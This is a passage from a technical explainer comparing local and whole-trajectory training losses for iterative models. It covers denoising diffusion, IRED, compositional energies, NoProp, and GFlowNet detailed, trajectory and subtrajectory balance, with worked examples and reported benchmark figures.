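This is the same at every state. Training reaches b = 1 whatever the starting point, step size or number of steps, because the target doesn't depend on the optimizer. However, two steps now take the candidate only to 0.19.

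If training can also adjust a, a correct slope at one state no longer determines the bowl. At y = 0, for example, a bowl with a = 2 and b = 0.5 also has the required slope of −1. Requiring the correct slope at two different states leaves only a = b = 1. A real landscape can vary in far more ways than a bowl, so it needs slope targets at many varied states, including ones that the optimizer rarely visits.

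A stop-gradient is still useful here when the training states come from the network's own run. Without it, a gradient through those states could lower the loss by moving later states to places where the slope is easier to match. Detaching the states means training can only correct the slope where it is wrong.

Deep supervision after every step already uses local targets in a literal sense, because its target is the right answer, and computing that answer doesn't require running later steps. These targets fail in the bowl example because one small step can't reach the answer from most starting points, so training distorts the landscape to compensate. The choice of target therefore matters at least as much as detaching the state, and in this example it matters far more. Detaching the state moved b from 6.29 to 6.90, while changing the target moved it to 1.

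*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* applies the same principle to larger networks by supervising the energy's gradient at a single step. In the bowl, the correct slope follows from the right answer and a chosen steepness. A landscape over images or probabilities has no such simple formula, so the slope targets have to come from data, a known reward or the network's own estimates. Only the first two provide targets that the network can't change.

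## Local targets fixed by data

One way to get correct slopes from data is to add random noise to a known right answer and train the landscape to point back towards that answer. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps, learn this way. Each noise level has its own target, and training never runs the optimizer.

### The denoising objective

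Let y be the right answer for an input x, ε a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and σ the noise level. The noisy answer is

ỹ = y + σε

and the loss compares the slope of the landscape at that point with the noise:

‖∇E(ỹ, x, σ) − ε‖²

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it moves the candidate back towards y when the landscape has the correct slope. Each training example uses the slope at only one point, so training does not backpropagate through a trajectory. At test time, the fixed optimizer starts from pure noise and descends the landscapes in order, from noisiest to cleanest.

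In the bowl example, the right answer is always 1, so ε = (ỹ − 1)/σ. A bowl with slope a(ỹ − b) has zero loss only if a = 1/σ and b = 1. Slope targets can determine both a and b only if the training states vary, and the noise makes them vary.

Usually a noisy state could have come from several answers. Suppose the right answer is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. A noisy answer of 0.5 is possible in both cases, but they imply different values of ε, and no slope can match both. If g is the slope that the network gives at ỹ, and m is the average of ε over all the cases that lead to ỹ, then

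average of (g − ε)² = (g − m)² + variance of ε

The network can change only the first term, so the best slope is m, the conditional expectation of the noise given ỹ. This amounts to estimating the clean answer as the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities given ỹ. As *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) notes, a denoiser trained with squared error converges to this average.

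With the two answers −1 and 1, the average is tanh(ỹ/σ²):

| Noise level σ | Best estimate at ỹ = 0.5 | Landscape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | One valley at 0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | One flat-bottomed valley at 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | Two valleys, very near −1 and 1 |

These landscapes also have a meaning that doesn't depend on the optimizer. Tweedie's formula, which plays a central role in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), relates the average clean answer to p(ỹ), the probability density of noisy answers:

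average clean answer = ỹ + σ² ∇log p(ỹ)

Rearranging it shows that the best landscape is −σ log p(ỹ), plus a constant. A candidate therefore has low energy if it is typical of correct answers with that amount of noise added.

Flow matching is closely related to denoising. It mixes the answer y and the noise ε as ỹ = ty + (1 − t)ε, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the answer). Its target is y − ε, the direction from the noise to the answer. The best prediction is again a conditional expectation.

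### Why one step gains nothing by helping another

With K noise levels, the full loss is a weighted sum:

w₁L₁(g₁) + w₂L₂(g₂) + ... + w_K L_K(g_K)

Here g_k is the slope function at level k and w_k is a positive weight. Each L_k depends only on the data, the noise and g_k. Suppose g₁ became less accurate in a way that gave the next step a state that was easier to refine. L₁ would rise, and no other term would fall, because the other terms use noisy versions of the right answers instead of the states the first step produces. In whole-trajectory training, the same change could reduce the loss.

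*Noise-Level Adjacency in Diffusion Training* (Tsui, Gu and Liu, 2026) proves this for all losses that treat each noise level separately. The best solution consists of the best function at each level, and is the same for any positive weights. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (Kim, 2026) makes the related point that when a network predicts the clean answer, the noise or the flow-matching direction, changing which of the three the error is measured in only changes the weights, so the best predictor stays the same.

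The argument is about what training rewards. It doesn't guarantee good results at run time, when each step receives the previous step's output, which may not look like a correct answer with noise added.

### Networks with limited capacity

The proof assumes that a network's function can vary freely at each noise level. Real networks share parameters across levels, so improving performance at one level can worsen it at another.

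In the two-answer example, the best estimate at ỹ = 0.5 is 0.46 for σ = 1 and 0.96 for σ = 0.5. Suppose a very small network can't distinguish these two values of σ and outputs one number for both. If both values count equally at that point, the network learns 0.71. If the second counts three times as much, it learns 0.84. Perhaps 0.9 would lead to the best final answer, but nothing in the loss would push the network there, because the loss weights and the training data determine the compromise.

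The compromise does affect the final answer. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that image quality is quite sensitive to how often training samples each noise level and how heavily it weights each one. *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy* (2023) treats the levels as different tasks and limits the weight on low noise levels so that they don't dominate. Developers who choose such weights by looking at finished images let the final result influence training. But they adjust only a few numbers that apply to every example, which leaves much less room for landscape shaping than a gradient that reaches every parameter.

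Tsui and colleagues measured how much sharing one network across noise levels matters by training separate networks for different ranges of levels. They compared FID on the CIFAR-10 image set, where a lower score means generated images are statistically closer to real ones. Sixteen separate networks scored 7.81 and one network of the same width covering all levels scored 9.45, but the sixteen had about sixteen times as many parameters in total. With 14 million parameters in total, one shared network scored 4.68, four separate ones 7.11 and sixteen 15.08.

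So sharing mainly saves parameters. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between neighbouring noise levels, which lets a feature learned for one level help with the next. In their tests, the network received a code for each noise level. Reversing the order of the codes barely changed the loss (from 0.4640 to 0.4633), while shuffling them raised it to 0.4761.

They also retrained one of the sixteen networks from a new random start and put it back among the other fifteen. FID changed only from 7.81 to 7.79. If the networks had relied on each other's peculiarities, the swap should have made FID worse. The result is a useful check but unsurprising, because networks trained separately on fixed targets have no way to learn to rely on each other. The same swap in a system trained end to end would be more informative.

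### A single landscape for all noise levels

Most diffusion models use a different function at each noise level and follow a set schedule through them. Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, instead train one function for every level and generate images by plain gradient descent. They start from the flow-matching mixture, reverse the sign of the target, and shrink it towards zero near real images. In its simplest form, the target slope is

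(ε − y)(1 − t)

For the bowl with a right answer of 1, this equals ỹ − 1 at every value of t, which is the slope of the honest bowl with a = 1 and b = 1.

This landscape works with more than one optimizer. Wang and Du got good images over a wide range of step sizes, while ordinary flow matching worked properly at only one. They could also add momentum to the descent, or stop it once the slope became small, which saved up to 60% of the network evaluations at similar quality. A landscape fitted to one step size, like the distorted bowls, would probably not tolerate these changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method reached an FID of 1.90, against 2.06 for a comparable flow-matching model.

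Two qualifications apply. The network isn't given the noise level, so even with unlimited capacity its slope at a given candidate is an average over all the levels that could have produced that candidate. This average depends on how often each level appears in training, but still not on the final image. The standard version also outputs slopes directly, and these only roughly match the slopes of a single energy function. A variant that computes an explicit energy removes this problem.

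### IRED

IRED, the method in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, applies denoising targets to the kind of reasoning tasks that IREM learned by backpropagating through its descent steps. It uses ten landscapes, from very smooth to very sharp. Each training update goes as follows:

1. Pick a problem x, its right answer y and one of the ten noise levels.
2. Form the noisy answer ỹ = √(1 − σ²)y + σε. Shrinking y keeps the overall scale similar at all levels.
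3. Penalize the squared difference between the landscape's slope at ỹ and the noise ε.
4. Corrupt y to make a wrong answer, add the same noise to it, and penalize the network unless the right answer has clearly lower energy.
5. Add the two losses and update the parameters.

At test time, IRED starts from random noise and takes several gradient steps on the smoothest landscape, keeping a step only if it lowers the energy. It then rescales the result and continues on the next, sharper landscape, an approach called annealing. The smooth landscapes move the candidate to roughly the right region before the sharper ones refine it.

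The fourth item is a contrastive loss. If E⁺ is the energy of the noisy right answer and E⁻ that of the noisy wrong one, the loss is

−log[exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻))]

The contrastive loss is 0.69 when the right and wrong answers have equal energy and 0.05 when the right answer's energy is lower by 3. IRED needs this loss because its slope targets are local. Comparing the depths of two distant valleys requires adding up the slopes along a path between them, and at low noise almost no training examples lie on that path. So a network can have accurate slopes around the right answer and still have a deeper valley elsewhere.

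On puzzles, IRED creates wrong answers by corrupting the data. For the matrix tasks, it also runs two gradient steps on the current landscape to find more convincing wrong answers. No gradient needs to flow back through these steps, but the network influences which wrong answers it trains on, so the data no longer fully determine them.

IRED did better than IREM on nearly everything they were both tested on, especially hard Sudokus:

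| Task | IREM | IRED |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Sudoku with fewer given numbers | 24.6% | 62.1% |
| Which points of a network are connected | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| The same, on larger networks | 89.8% | 93.8% |
| First move of a shortest path | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| The same, on larger networks | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Matrix inversion (error, lower is better) | 0.0108 | 0.0095 |

IRED performed well without a gradient through the optimizer, but it differs from IREM in several other ways, so the table doesn't show what removing the gradient contributed. Without the contrastive loss, IRED still solved 59.7% of the hard Sudokus, and it solved 45.1% when also limited to one optimization step per landscape. On shortest paths, IRED without the contrastive loss scored 88.6%, slightly below IREM.

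Extra steps at test time also did no harm. Going from 10 to 40 steps reduced the error from 0.2110 to 0.2063 on harder matrix inversions and made almost no difference on ordinary ones. In some failed Sudokus, however, a partly wrong board had lower energy than the correct one. Training didn't reward this error for steering the optimizer, but it is still serious for anyone who relies on the energy.

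### Adding energies together

An energy that describes a requirement, and not just a route to an answer, should remain useful when combined with others. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, tested this on the eight-queens problem, in which eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They trained an energy for valid single rows, using the denoising and contrastive losses, and then summed copies of it for all the rows, columns and diagonals.

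A search that kept 1,024 candidates and repeatedly favoured those with low energy found a correct board in 97 of 100 attempts, while the best competing method succeeded in 41. The number of successes fell to 6 without the contrastive loss and to 0 without the denoising loss. The relative energies of the minima matter a lot because the search uses them to choose between candidates and because each added energy can create new false minima.

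The distorted bowls would work poorly when added to others. Adding an undistorted bowl (a = 1, b = 1) to one trained through a single step (a = 1, b = 10) puts the lowest point of the sum at 5.5, even though each bowl gives the right answer under its own training conditions. Oarga and Du didn't compare their energies with ones trained through the optimizer, so it's unclear how large this effect would be in practice. Dai and Du add that composition also depends on the relative scales of the energies and on how easily an optimizer can search their sum.

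The second test used 3-SAT, in which a solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Oarga and Du trained an energy function on single clauses and summed one copy per clause. The summed energy solved 57 of 100 problems with 20 variables. Fine-tuning it on full solutions, with the same denoising loss, raised this to 91. The fine-tuning targets still come from data and no gradient passes between steps, but the loss now applies only to the sum. An error in one clause's energy can cancel an error in another's, so each energy may describe its own clause less reliably. Local targets keep steps from adapting to each other, but parts that share a target can still do so.

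### Training blocks separately

Denoising can also replace backpropagation between the layers of an ordinary network. *NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) builds an image classifier from ten blocks. Each block takes the image and a noisy version of its label and learns to predict the clean label, without needing the output of any other block during training. At test time, the first block receives pure noise in place of the noisy label, and each later block refines the previous block's label estimate.

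With a fixed code for each label, the classifier and a similar network trained with backpropagation were both right 45.9% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of object. Li and colleagues also tried learned codes, which raised the classifier's accuracy to 46.1%, against 47.8% for backpropagation. Learned codes make the target partly trainable, so the network needs another loss to stop different labels from collapsing onto the same code. These accuracies are low by current standards, and the test provides little evidence about large networks.

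Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, tried larger and more varied models. They split a transformer into blocks and assigned each a range of noise levels. An image classifier trained in three separate blocks reached 59.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.3% for end-to-end training. For image generation on ImageNet, the number of blocks mattered:

| Separately trained blocks | FID (lower is better) |
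|---|---|
| 1 (end to end) | 12.09 |
| 2 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 11.90 |
| 6 | 14.43 |

A few blocks improved on end-to-end training, perhaps because each could specialize. With six blocks, each had only four layers, and quality suffered.

Shing and colleagues' most relevant experiment used the design of the looped language model Huginn, whose usual training backpropagates through only the last eight of its 32 loops. They replaced this with denoising at a single randomly chosen noise level, so training needed only one pass. A score for the similarity of generated text to human text rose from 0.49 to 0.70. The experiment shows that a looped model can learn to refine text without any gradient between its loops, although generating fluent short texts is a limited test of reasoning.

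Avoiding backpropagation doesn't by itself make each layer's training signal independent of the other layers. *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026) compares NoProp, whose blocks learn from the label alone, with methods such as direct feedback alignment. Direct feedback alignment sends the error of the final output to every layer through fixed random connections, so each layer learns from an error that depends on all the others, even though no gradient passes from layer to layer.

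### Steps without a target in the data

Denoising works only if there is a known answer and partly corrupted versions of it make sensible intermediate states. This is true of images, labels and completed Sudokus, but much less clear for a long calculation whose useful intermediate states are partial results that look nothing like a noisy final answer. Denoising can also constrain the architecture. DiffusionBlocks, for example, requires each block's input and output to have the same size.

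Hidden scratch states are the hardest to give local targets, because no dataset contains their correct values. A network might use such a state to store a list of options it has ruled out, or a number it will need later, in a form learned during training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NoProp doesn't learn intermediate representations in the usual sense, because its designers specify them in advance as noisy labels. IRED has no additional memory, and according to its paper, this will probably hurt performance on tasks that benefit from storing intermediate results.

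Memory added to a denoising system has to be trained. If the only loss is on the current step's answer, with a stop-gradient before the next step, nothing trains the network to store information that only becomes useful later. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a Sudoku solver, tested with and without memory, whose steps each have a denoising target. Its training still carries gradients back through four steps at a time. The solver reached 99.90% on Sudoku-Extreme, so the combination is clearly effective, but within each group of four steps, training again rewards an early step for helping a later one.

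In the two-answer example, one large step from strong noise leads to an average of −1 and 1, which is close to 0 and never correct. Many small steps avoid this because the early ones move the candidate only slightly towards one side and later ones respond to the result. But users want images quickly, so developers often fine-tune a trained diffusion model to take a few large steps. Progressive distillation trains one step to reproduce the effect of two, and consistency models train predictions at different noise levels to agree. Tsui and colleagues point out that such objectives compare two noise levels and so build an order into the loss. The independence argument then no longer applies. Backpropagating through a run of only four steps also takes little compute, so developers can easily fine-tune the whole run on the quality of the final answer, which restores the incentive that the denoising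 targets had removed.

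## Local and whole-trajectory balance losses in GFlowNets

Denoising needs examples of right answers, and for many problems nobody has them. There may only be a reward, a function that scores any finished object. A chemist might have a program that estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, but no collection of molecules that bind well. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained to build objects piece by piece and to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. Bengio and colleagues also consider them for the Scientist AI.

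Researchers can train the same GFlowNet with a loss on single steps, on whole trajectories or on segments of any length. The reward is fixed in each case, so GFlowNets allow a fairly clean comparison of local and whole-trajectory losses.

### States, flows and policies

A state s is a partly built object, such as the first few letters of a word. Every trajectory starts at an empty object s₀ and ends at a finished object x with reward R(x). The forward policy P_F(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to the next state s′. The probability of a trajectory is the product of these probabilities over its steps. After successful training, the network finishes at x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all rewards.

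Computing Z directly is usually impossible because there are too many objects. It may also be possible to build the same object in many orders, and its probability is the sum over all of them. GFlowNets deal with both problems by treating reward as water that flows from the start through the states. R(x) units leave at each finished object x, and the state flow F(s) is the total amount that passes through s. The backward policy P_B(s|s′) is the share of the flow into s′ that comes from s. If a state has only one possible predecessor, as in text that a model writes from left to right, this share is always 1.

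### Three balance losses

Detailed balance requires the two policies to agree about the flow along every step:

F(s) P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) P_B(s|s′)

For a finished object, F(x) is the known reward R(x). The network estimates the other flows and both policies, and the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

L_DB = (log [F(s) P_F(s′|s) / (F(s′) P_B(s|s′))])²

The target for one step therefore contains F(s′), the network's own estimate for the next state, much like a learned value in reinforcement learning.

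Trajectory balance multiplies the detailed balance conditions along a complete trajectory. The flows at intermediate states cancel, which leaves

L_TB = (log [Z P_F(s₁|s₀) ··· P_F(x|s_{n−1}) / (R(x) P_B(s₀|s₁) ··· P_B(s_{n−1}|x))])²

Here Z is a single learned number, and the network doesn't need to estimate F(s). *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) introduced this loss because credit from the reward was slow to reach early steps under detailed balance.

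Subtrajectory balance applies the same idea to any segment of a trajectory, from s_i to s_j:

L_ij = (log [F(s_i) P_F(s_{i+1}|s_i) ··· P_F(s_j|s_{j−1}) / (F(s_j) P_B(s_i|s_{i+1}) ··· P_B(s_{j−1}|s_j))])²

Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, average this over all segments, with a weight that depends on length:

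L = Σ λ^(j−i) L_ij / Σ λ^(j−i)

As λ approaches zero, only single steps count, and the loss becomes the average detailed balance loss. As λ grows without limit, only the complete trajectory counts, and the loss becomes trajectory balance. With λ = 1, all segments have the same weight.

The quantity inside each square is the log residual. A segment's log residual is the sum of the log residuals of its steps, because each intermediate flow appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels.

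### A worked example

Suppose the start state leads to A or B. From A, the network can go to x1, with reward 1, or x2, with reward 3. From B, it can only go to x3, with reward 4. Each of these states has one predecessor, so the backward probability P_B is always 1. The correct flows are F(A) = 4 and F(B) = 4, so Z = 8 and the network should choose A half the time.

Now suppose the network wrongly estimates F(A) as 1 but gives the correct probabilities, 1/4 and 3/4, for the choice after A. The steps out of the start fit this estimate perfectly if Z = 5 and P_F(A) = 1/5.

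| Step or path | Ratio | Log residual |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 5 × 1/5 ÷ 1 | 0 |
| Start to B | 5 × 4/5 ÷ 4 | 0 |
| A to x1 | 1 × 1/4 ÷ 1 | −1.39 |
| A to x2 | 1 × 3/4 ÷ 3 | −1.39 |
| B to x3 | 4 × 1 ÷ 4 | 0 |
| Whole path to x1 | 5 × 1/5 × 1/4 ÷ 1 | −1.39 |
| Whole path to x2 | 5 × 1/5 × 3/4 ÷ 3 | −1.39 |
| Whole path to x3 | 5 × 4/5 × 1 ÷ 4 | 0 |

The network picks A far too rarely, but detailed balance gives that choice a loss of zero. The only errors are on the steps after A, where a flow of 1 has to supply rewards of 1 and 3. Trajectory balance instead computes a single error for the whole path, including the choice of A.

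Detailed balance then corrects the mistake in stages. Training on the steps after A first raises F(A). Once F(A) has reached 2, for example, the step from the start to A has a log residual of −0.69, and training only then raises P_F(A). In a trajectory of 100 steps, the effect of an unexpected reward may have to pass back through 100 such stages.

The repair is also slower than it needs to be. F(A) is also in the loss for the step from the start to A, and as Madan and colleagues note, the gradient of that loss acts on F(A) too. It pulls F(A) back down towards the old, wrong value. On a path through A with F(A) at 2, this pull exactly cancels the upward pull from the step after A, so F(A) stalls until Z or P_F(A) has risen. A stop-gradient on F(A) in the earlier step's loss would remove the downward pull.

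Trajectory balance corrects Z and P_F(A) immediately, but it also changes steps that were already right. A path to x1 raises P_F(x1|A) along with Z and P_F(A), and a path to x2 does the same for P_F(x2|A). These changes to the choice after A cancel over many sampled paths, but each path moves that choice away from its correct value, which makes the training signal noisier.

Subtrajectory balance lies between the two. For the path to x1, the squared log residuals are 0 and 1.92 for the single steps and 1.92 for the whole path:

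| λ | Loss on the path to x1 |
|---|---|
| Near 0 (detailed balance) | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.28 |
| Very large (trajectory balance) | 1.92 |

### Credit without a gradient between steps

Even trajectory balance doesn't backpropagate through the states. Training samples a trajectory and then treats its states as constants. If δ is the log residual and the backward policy is fixed, the gradient is

2δ · (∇log Z + Σ ∇log P_F(s_t|s_{t−1}))

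Each step contributes only its own direct effect to the gradient, multiplied by the same number δ. The Jacobians that carry credit from step to step in whole-trajectory training don't appear, so adding stop-gradients between the states would change nothing. But early steps still get credit for what happens later, because δ depends on the final reward and the probability of every step.

A stop-gradient between states does not guarantee local training, because the loss can still combine the whole trajectory into one number and pass that number to every step. In diffusion samplers, for example, blocking the gradient can make little difference.

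### Diffusion samplers trained to match a reward

A diffusion sampler starts from noise and takes many small random steps, like the image generators that learn by denoising. However, it has no data to learn from, only an energy E(x), and should produce x with probability proportional to exp(−E(x)). That quantity plays the part of the reward. Berner, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *From discrete-time policies to continuous-time diffusion samplers*, write one step as

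x(n+1) = x(n) + μ(x(n), t) Δt + σ √Δt ξ

where μ is the network's output, Δt is the length of the step, σ sets the amount of noise and ξ is a fresh random draw. A small change in x(n) changes x(n+1) smoothly, so here the gradient can pass through the whole simulation, Jacobians included.

The path integral sampler, an earlier method that Berner and colleagues include in their tests, trains by backpropagating through the states it samples. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the sampler's trajectories with those produced by gradually turning correct samples into noise. Trajectory balance and detailed balance can train the same sampler while treating the sampled states as constants. They can also learn from trajectories produced by another process, which the path integral sampler can't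 do.

When the trajectories come from the current network, though, the average trajectory balance gradient for the forward policy is the gradient of that same KL divergence, up to a constant factor. So the two methods push the sampler in the same direction on average, although only one backpropagates through the states. In this case, detaching the states changes the gradient noise and memory use but not the behaviour that training rewards.

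This is less worrying than it was for the learned bowls. If the designers fix the noising process in advance, as Berner and colleagues do, the loss has a single best solution, which determines the distribution of states at every step, including the last. Once the other steps are right, an early step can't improve the loss by deviating from its correct distribution. If training can also adjust the noising process, many solutions are equally good, and the loss no longer determines the distributions at the intermediate steps.

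Local losses have had mixed results in these samplers. Berner and colleagues proved that as the steps get shorter, the detailed balance conditions approach the differential equation that governs how a probability density changes over time, and the trajectory balance loss approaches a continuous-time counterpart. A sampler can therefore train with a few long steps and run with many short ones. In experiments with up to 1,600 dimensions, they trained samplers with far fewer steps than the 100 equal steps used for evaluation. Random step lengths worked better than equal ones when training trajectories had few steps, and the best samplers matched existing methods with a fraction of the computation. Short training trajectories also make local losses more practical, since information about the reward has to propagate back through fewer steps.

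These samplers worked with a different number of steps than they were trained with, so they had not overfitted to that number as some learned energies do. Varying the step lengths probably helped, as did using a loss whose solution barely depends on them.

Other recent work is less favourable to purely local training. *Stop the Sampler! Classifier-Based Adaptive Stopping for Sampling Kernels* (2026) reports that detailed balance performed poorly in continuous spaces. It uses a trajectory balance loss on prefixes instead of subtrajectory balance, because the number of segments grows quadratically with trajectory length. Madan and colleagues had considered the extra computation minor, since all the segments reuse the same network outputs. According to *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025), subtrajectory balance can improve credit assignment, but it estimates the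 densities of intermediate states with more bias than trajectory balance does.

### Early comparisons

The original comparisons of GFlowNet losses date from 2022 and 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards. Whitammer and colleagues found that detailed balance and trajectory balance reached the same result on simple grids, with trajectory balance slightly faster in four dimensions. The losses differed more on longer construction tasks. When the network built 120-bit strings, detailed balance, the local loss, did better if each step added more bits, which shortened the trajectory. Trajectory balance did well at every trajectory length.

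They also trained networks to design antimicrobial peptides, which are short protein sequences that kill microbes. The 100 best designs had an average reward of 0.85 with trajectory balance and 0.78 with detailed balance. Madan and colleagues repeated this test and added a harder one with fluorescent proteins, each 237 amino acids long:

| Measure for the 100 best designs | Detailed balance | Trajectory balance | Subtrajectory balance |
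|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides: reward | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Peptides: diversity | 12.6 | 31.4 | 42.2 |
| Fluorescent proteins: reward | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Fluorescent proteins: diversity | 190 | 204 | 204 |

The advantage over detailed balance was larger for the longer sequences, as expected if slow credit assignment is the problem. But these figures describe only the best objects each network found, and a GFlowNet should also produce mediocre objects at the right rate.

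Madan and colleagues compared the gradients of these losses on an 8×8 grid, using separate parameters for every state so that parameter sharing couldn't affect the result. Gradients from small batches of trajectories matched those from a large batch most closely under detailed balance and least closely under trajectory balance. At some points in training, a small-batch subtrajectory balance gradient estimated the large-batch trajectory balance gradient better than a small-batch trajectory balance gradient did, because its much lower noise outweighed its small bias.

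Local losses also improve when the reward can score unfinished objects. Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories*, write the flow as

F(s) = exp(−E(s)) · F̃(s)

where E(s) is the known energy of the partial object and F̃(s) is a learned correction for what is still to come. In the worked example, suppose that the reward function gives the half-built object A a score of 3. If the network starts with F̃(A) = 1, its estimate of F(A) is already 3, and P_F(A) starts at 3/7 instead of 1/5. The partial score doesn't have to be right, because the correct sampler still has zero loss and training can adjust F̃.

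In a task of choosing a set of elements with known energies, this loss beat all three standard losses by a margin that grew with the size of the set. Trajectory balance got worse on the larger sets, presumably because its gradients are noisier. The new loss learned almost as well from trajectories that never reached a finished object as from complete ones. So a local loss can do very well when part of each target comes from a known function. The standard local loss performs worse mainly because its intermediate targets start as guesses.

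### Several flows can give the same sampler

The worked example has only one correct value for F(A), but this changes when objects have several construction orders. Add an object x4 with reward 2 that the network can reach from either A or B. If a share w of its flow comes through A, then

F(A) = 4 + 2w and F(B) = 6 − 2w

Every w from 0 to 1 gives a perfect sampler, so F(A) can be any value from 4 to 6 unless the designers fix the backward policy, which determines w.

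Training can use this freedom to adapt the intermediate flows to suit the network. On the grid task, Whitammer and colleagues saw that networks with a learned backward policy tended to make all their moves in one direction before starting on the other. They suggest that this pattern is simpler for the network to represent. On the larger grid, these networks also learned much faster than those with a fixed backward policy. This resembles a harmless form of landscape shaping, because the distribution of finished objects is still correct.

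The choice of flow matters more for objects that the network hasn't seen. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies strings that grow by one letter at either end. Suppose two strings of equal length have the same reward. If the longest piece they share explains that reward, sending more flow through it should help the network find other high-reward strings that contain it.

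Shen and colleagues proved that with a uniform backward policy, the shared piece gets little flow. In strings of length n, the ratio of its flow to the total flow of the other length-k pieces in one of the strings is on average 2/(n − k). For strings of ten letters that share a piece of four, that is one third. They also analysed a simplified form of trajectory balance with a separate flow for every trajectory. On average, each update adds more flow through the other pieces than through the shared one, unless the shared piece already has at least n − k times the average flow of the others.

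The proposed loss guides the flow towards pieces that occur in high-reward objects. Combined with two other changes, it reached the correct average reward on one molecule task in 5,570 training rounds, compared with 45,840 for ordinary trajectory balance. But on a DNA task it reached only 73% of the target average, compared with 78% for trajectory balance. The theorem identifies a real bias in a simple setting, but correcting it doesn't always help in practice.

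### Shared prefixes in language models

More recent work applies GFlowNets to language models, which build text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, trained a model with about a billion parameters to complete molecules written as text. Trajectory balance concentrated on a few shared beginnings and stopped early. Subtrajectory balance wrote longer strings, but most were not valid molecules:

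| Loss | Valid molecules | Average length in tokens | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 99.8% | 3.1 | 0.717 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 32.8% | 8.4 | 0.755 |
| RapTB | 99.6% | 6.1 | 0.740 |
| RapTB with more varied replay | 98.8% | 7.4 | 0.844 |

The failure of subtrajectory balance has an instructive cause. A language model can stop after any prefix, so the probability of stopping and the reward for stopping together determine the flow through that prefix:

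F(s) = R(s) / P(stop|s)

Wang and colleagues use this to avoid learning F(s) separately. The log residual of a segment then contains only the difference between the log-probabilities of stopping at its two ends, which doesn't change if training lowers both by the same amount. In a task that asked for arithmetic expressions equal to 24, the log-probability of stopping fell to about −80, and only 23% of the outputs were correct, compared with almost all under trajectory balance. Requiring every segment to begin at the start of the trajectory, and learning Z again, restored accuracy to 99.9%.

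Many local losses shared one set of stopping probabilities, and training could reduce the losses by shifting those probabilities instead of improving the choice of tokens. This is close to landscape shaping, although no gradient passed through the sampled states.

RapTB keeps trajectory balance as its main loss and adds local losses on trajectory prefixes, with a stop-gradient on the stopping probability in these local losses. Without the stop-gradient, the average length dropped from 6.1 tokens to 3.4 and the score from 0.740 to 0.714. The stop-gradient helped because it kept the local losses from distorting the stopping probability. However, the prefix targets include the best reward found later in the same trajectory, so the local losses aren't generally zero for a perfect sampler. They can move the solution slightly, by an amount that shrinks as their weight decreases.

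Much of trajectory balance's failure came from its training examples. In the arithmetic task, it found about 5 different solutions when training mostly replayed earlier high-reward outputs, while RapTB found 247. When both could replay examples from the full list of solutions, trajectory balance found 5,198 and RapTB found 5,221.

### When a small loss means a good sampler

All three balance losses guarantee that if the loss is zero on every step, segment or trajectory, the network samples exactly in proportion to the reward. But training measures the loss only on sampled trajectories, which usually come from the network itself, so the network could also lower its average loss by avoiding trajectories where the loss is high.

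Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, separate the two effects. If Q is the sampling distribution and L the loss on a trajectory, the full gradient of the average loss is

average of ∇L + average of L ∇log Q

The ∇L term corrects errors on the sampled trajectories, and the ∇log Q term makes trajectories with a large loss less likely. Standard training omits the second term, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the sampling distribution.

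In the worked example, with Z held at 4, P_F(A) set to 0.1, and the choice after A kept correct, the average trajectory balance loss is 0.54. Reducing P_F(A) to 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.21, even though the sampler then almost never produces x1 or x2. The full gradient moves P_F(A) down, while the standard gradient moves it up towards the correct value of 1/2. A stop-gradient between sampled states does nothing in trajectory balance, but the one in the standard gradient removes an incentive to avoid errors instead of fixing them.

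Dall'Antonia and colleagues also reversed the sign of the omitted term and applied it only to trajectories with negative log residuals, which the network samples too rarely. On a grid task with ring-shaped regions of high reward, the total variation distance from the target fell from 0.639 under standard trajectory balance to 0.110. This distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In a search for peptides, the average number of different sequences that passed the screening test rose from 111 to 11,637.

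Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved how far a sampler can be from the target when its loss is small but not zero. They measure the distance by symmetric KL, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and show that

symmetric KL ≤ c · √(C × average squared log residual)

C measures how badly the training samples neglect the places where the sampler is wrong, and c is the total size of the mismatch between the network's flows and the correct ones. In the worked example, under trajectory balance:

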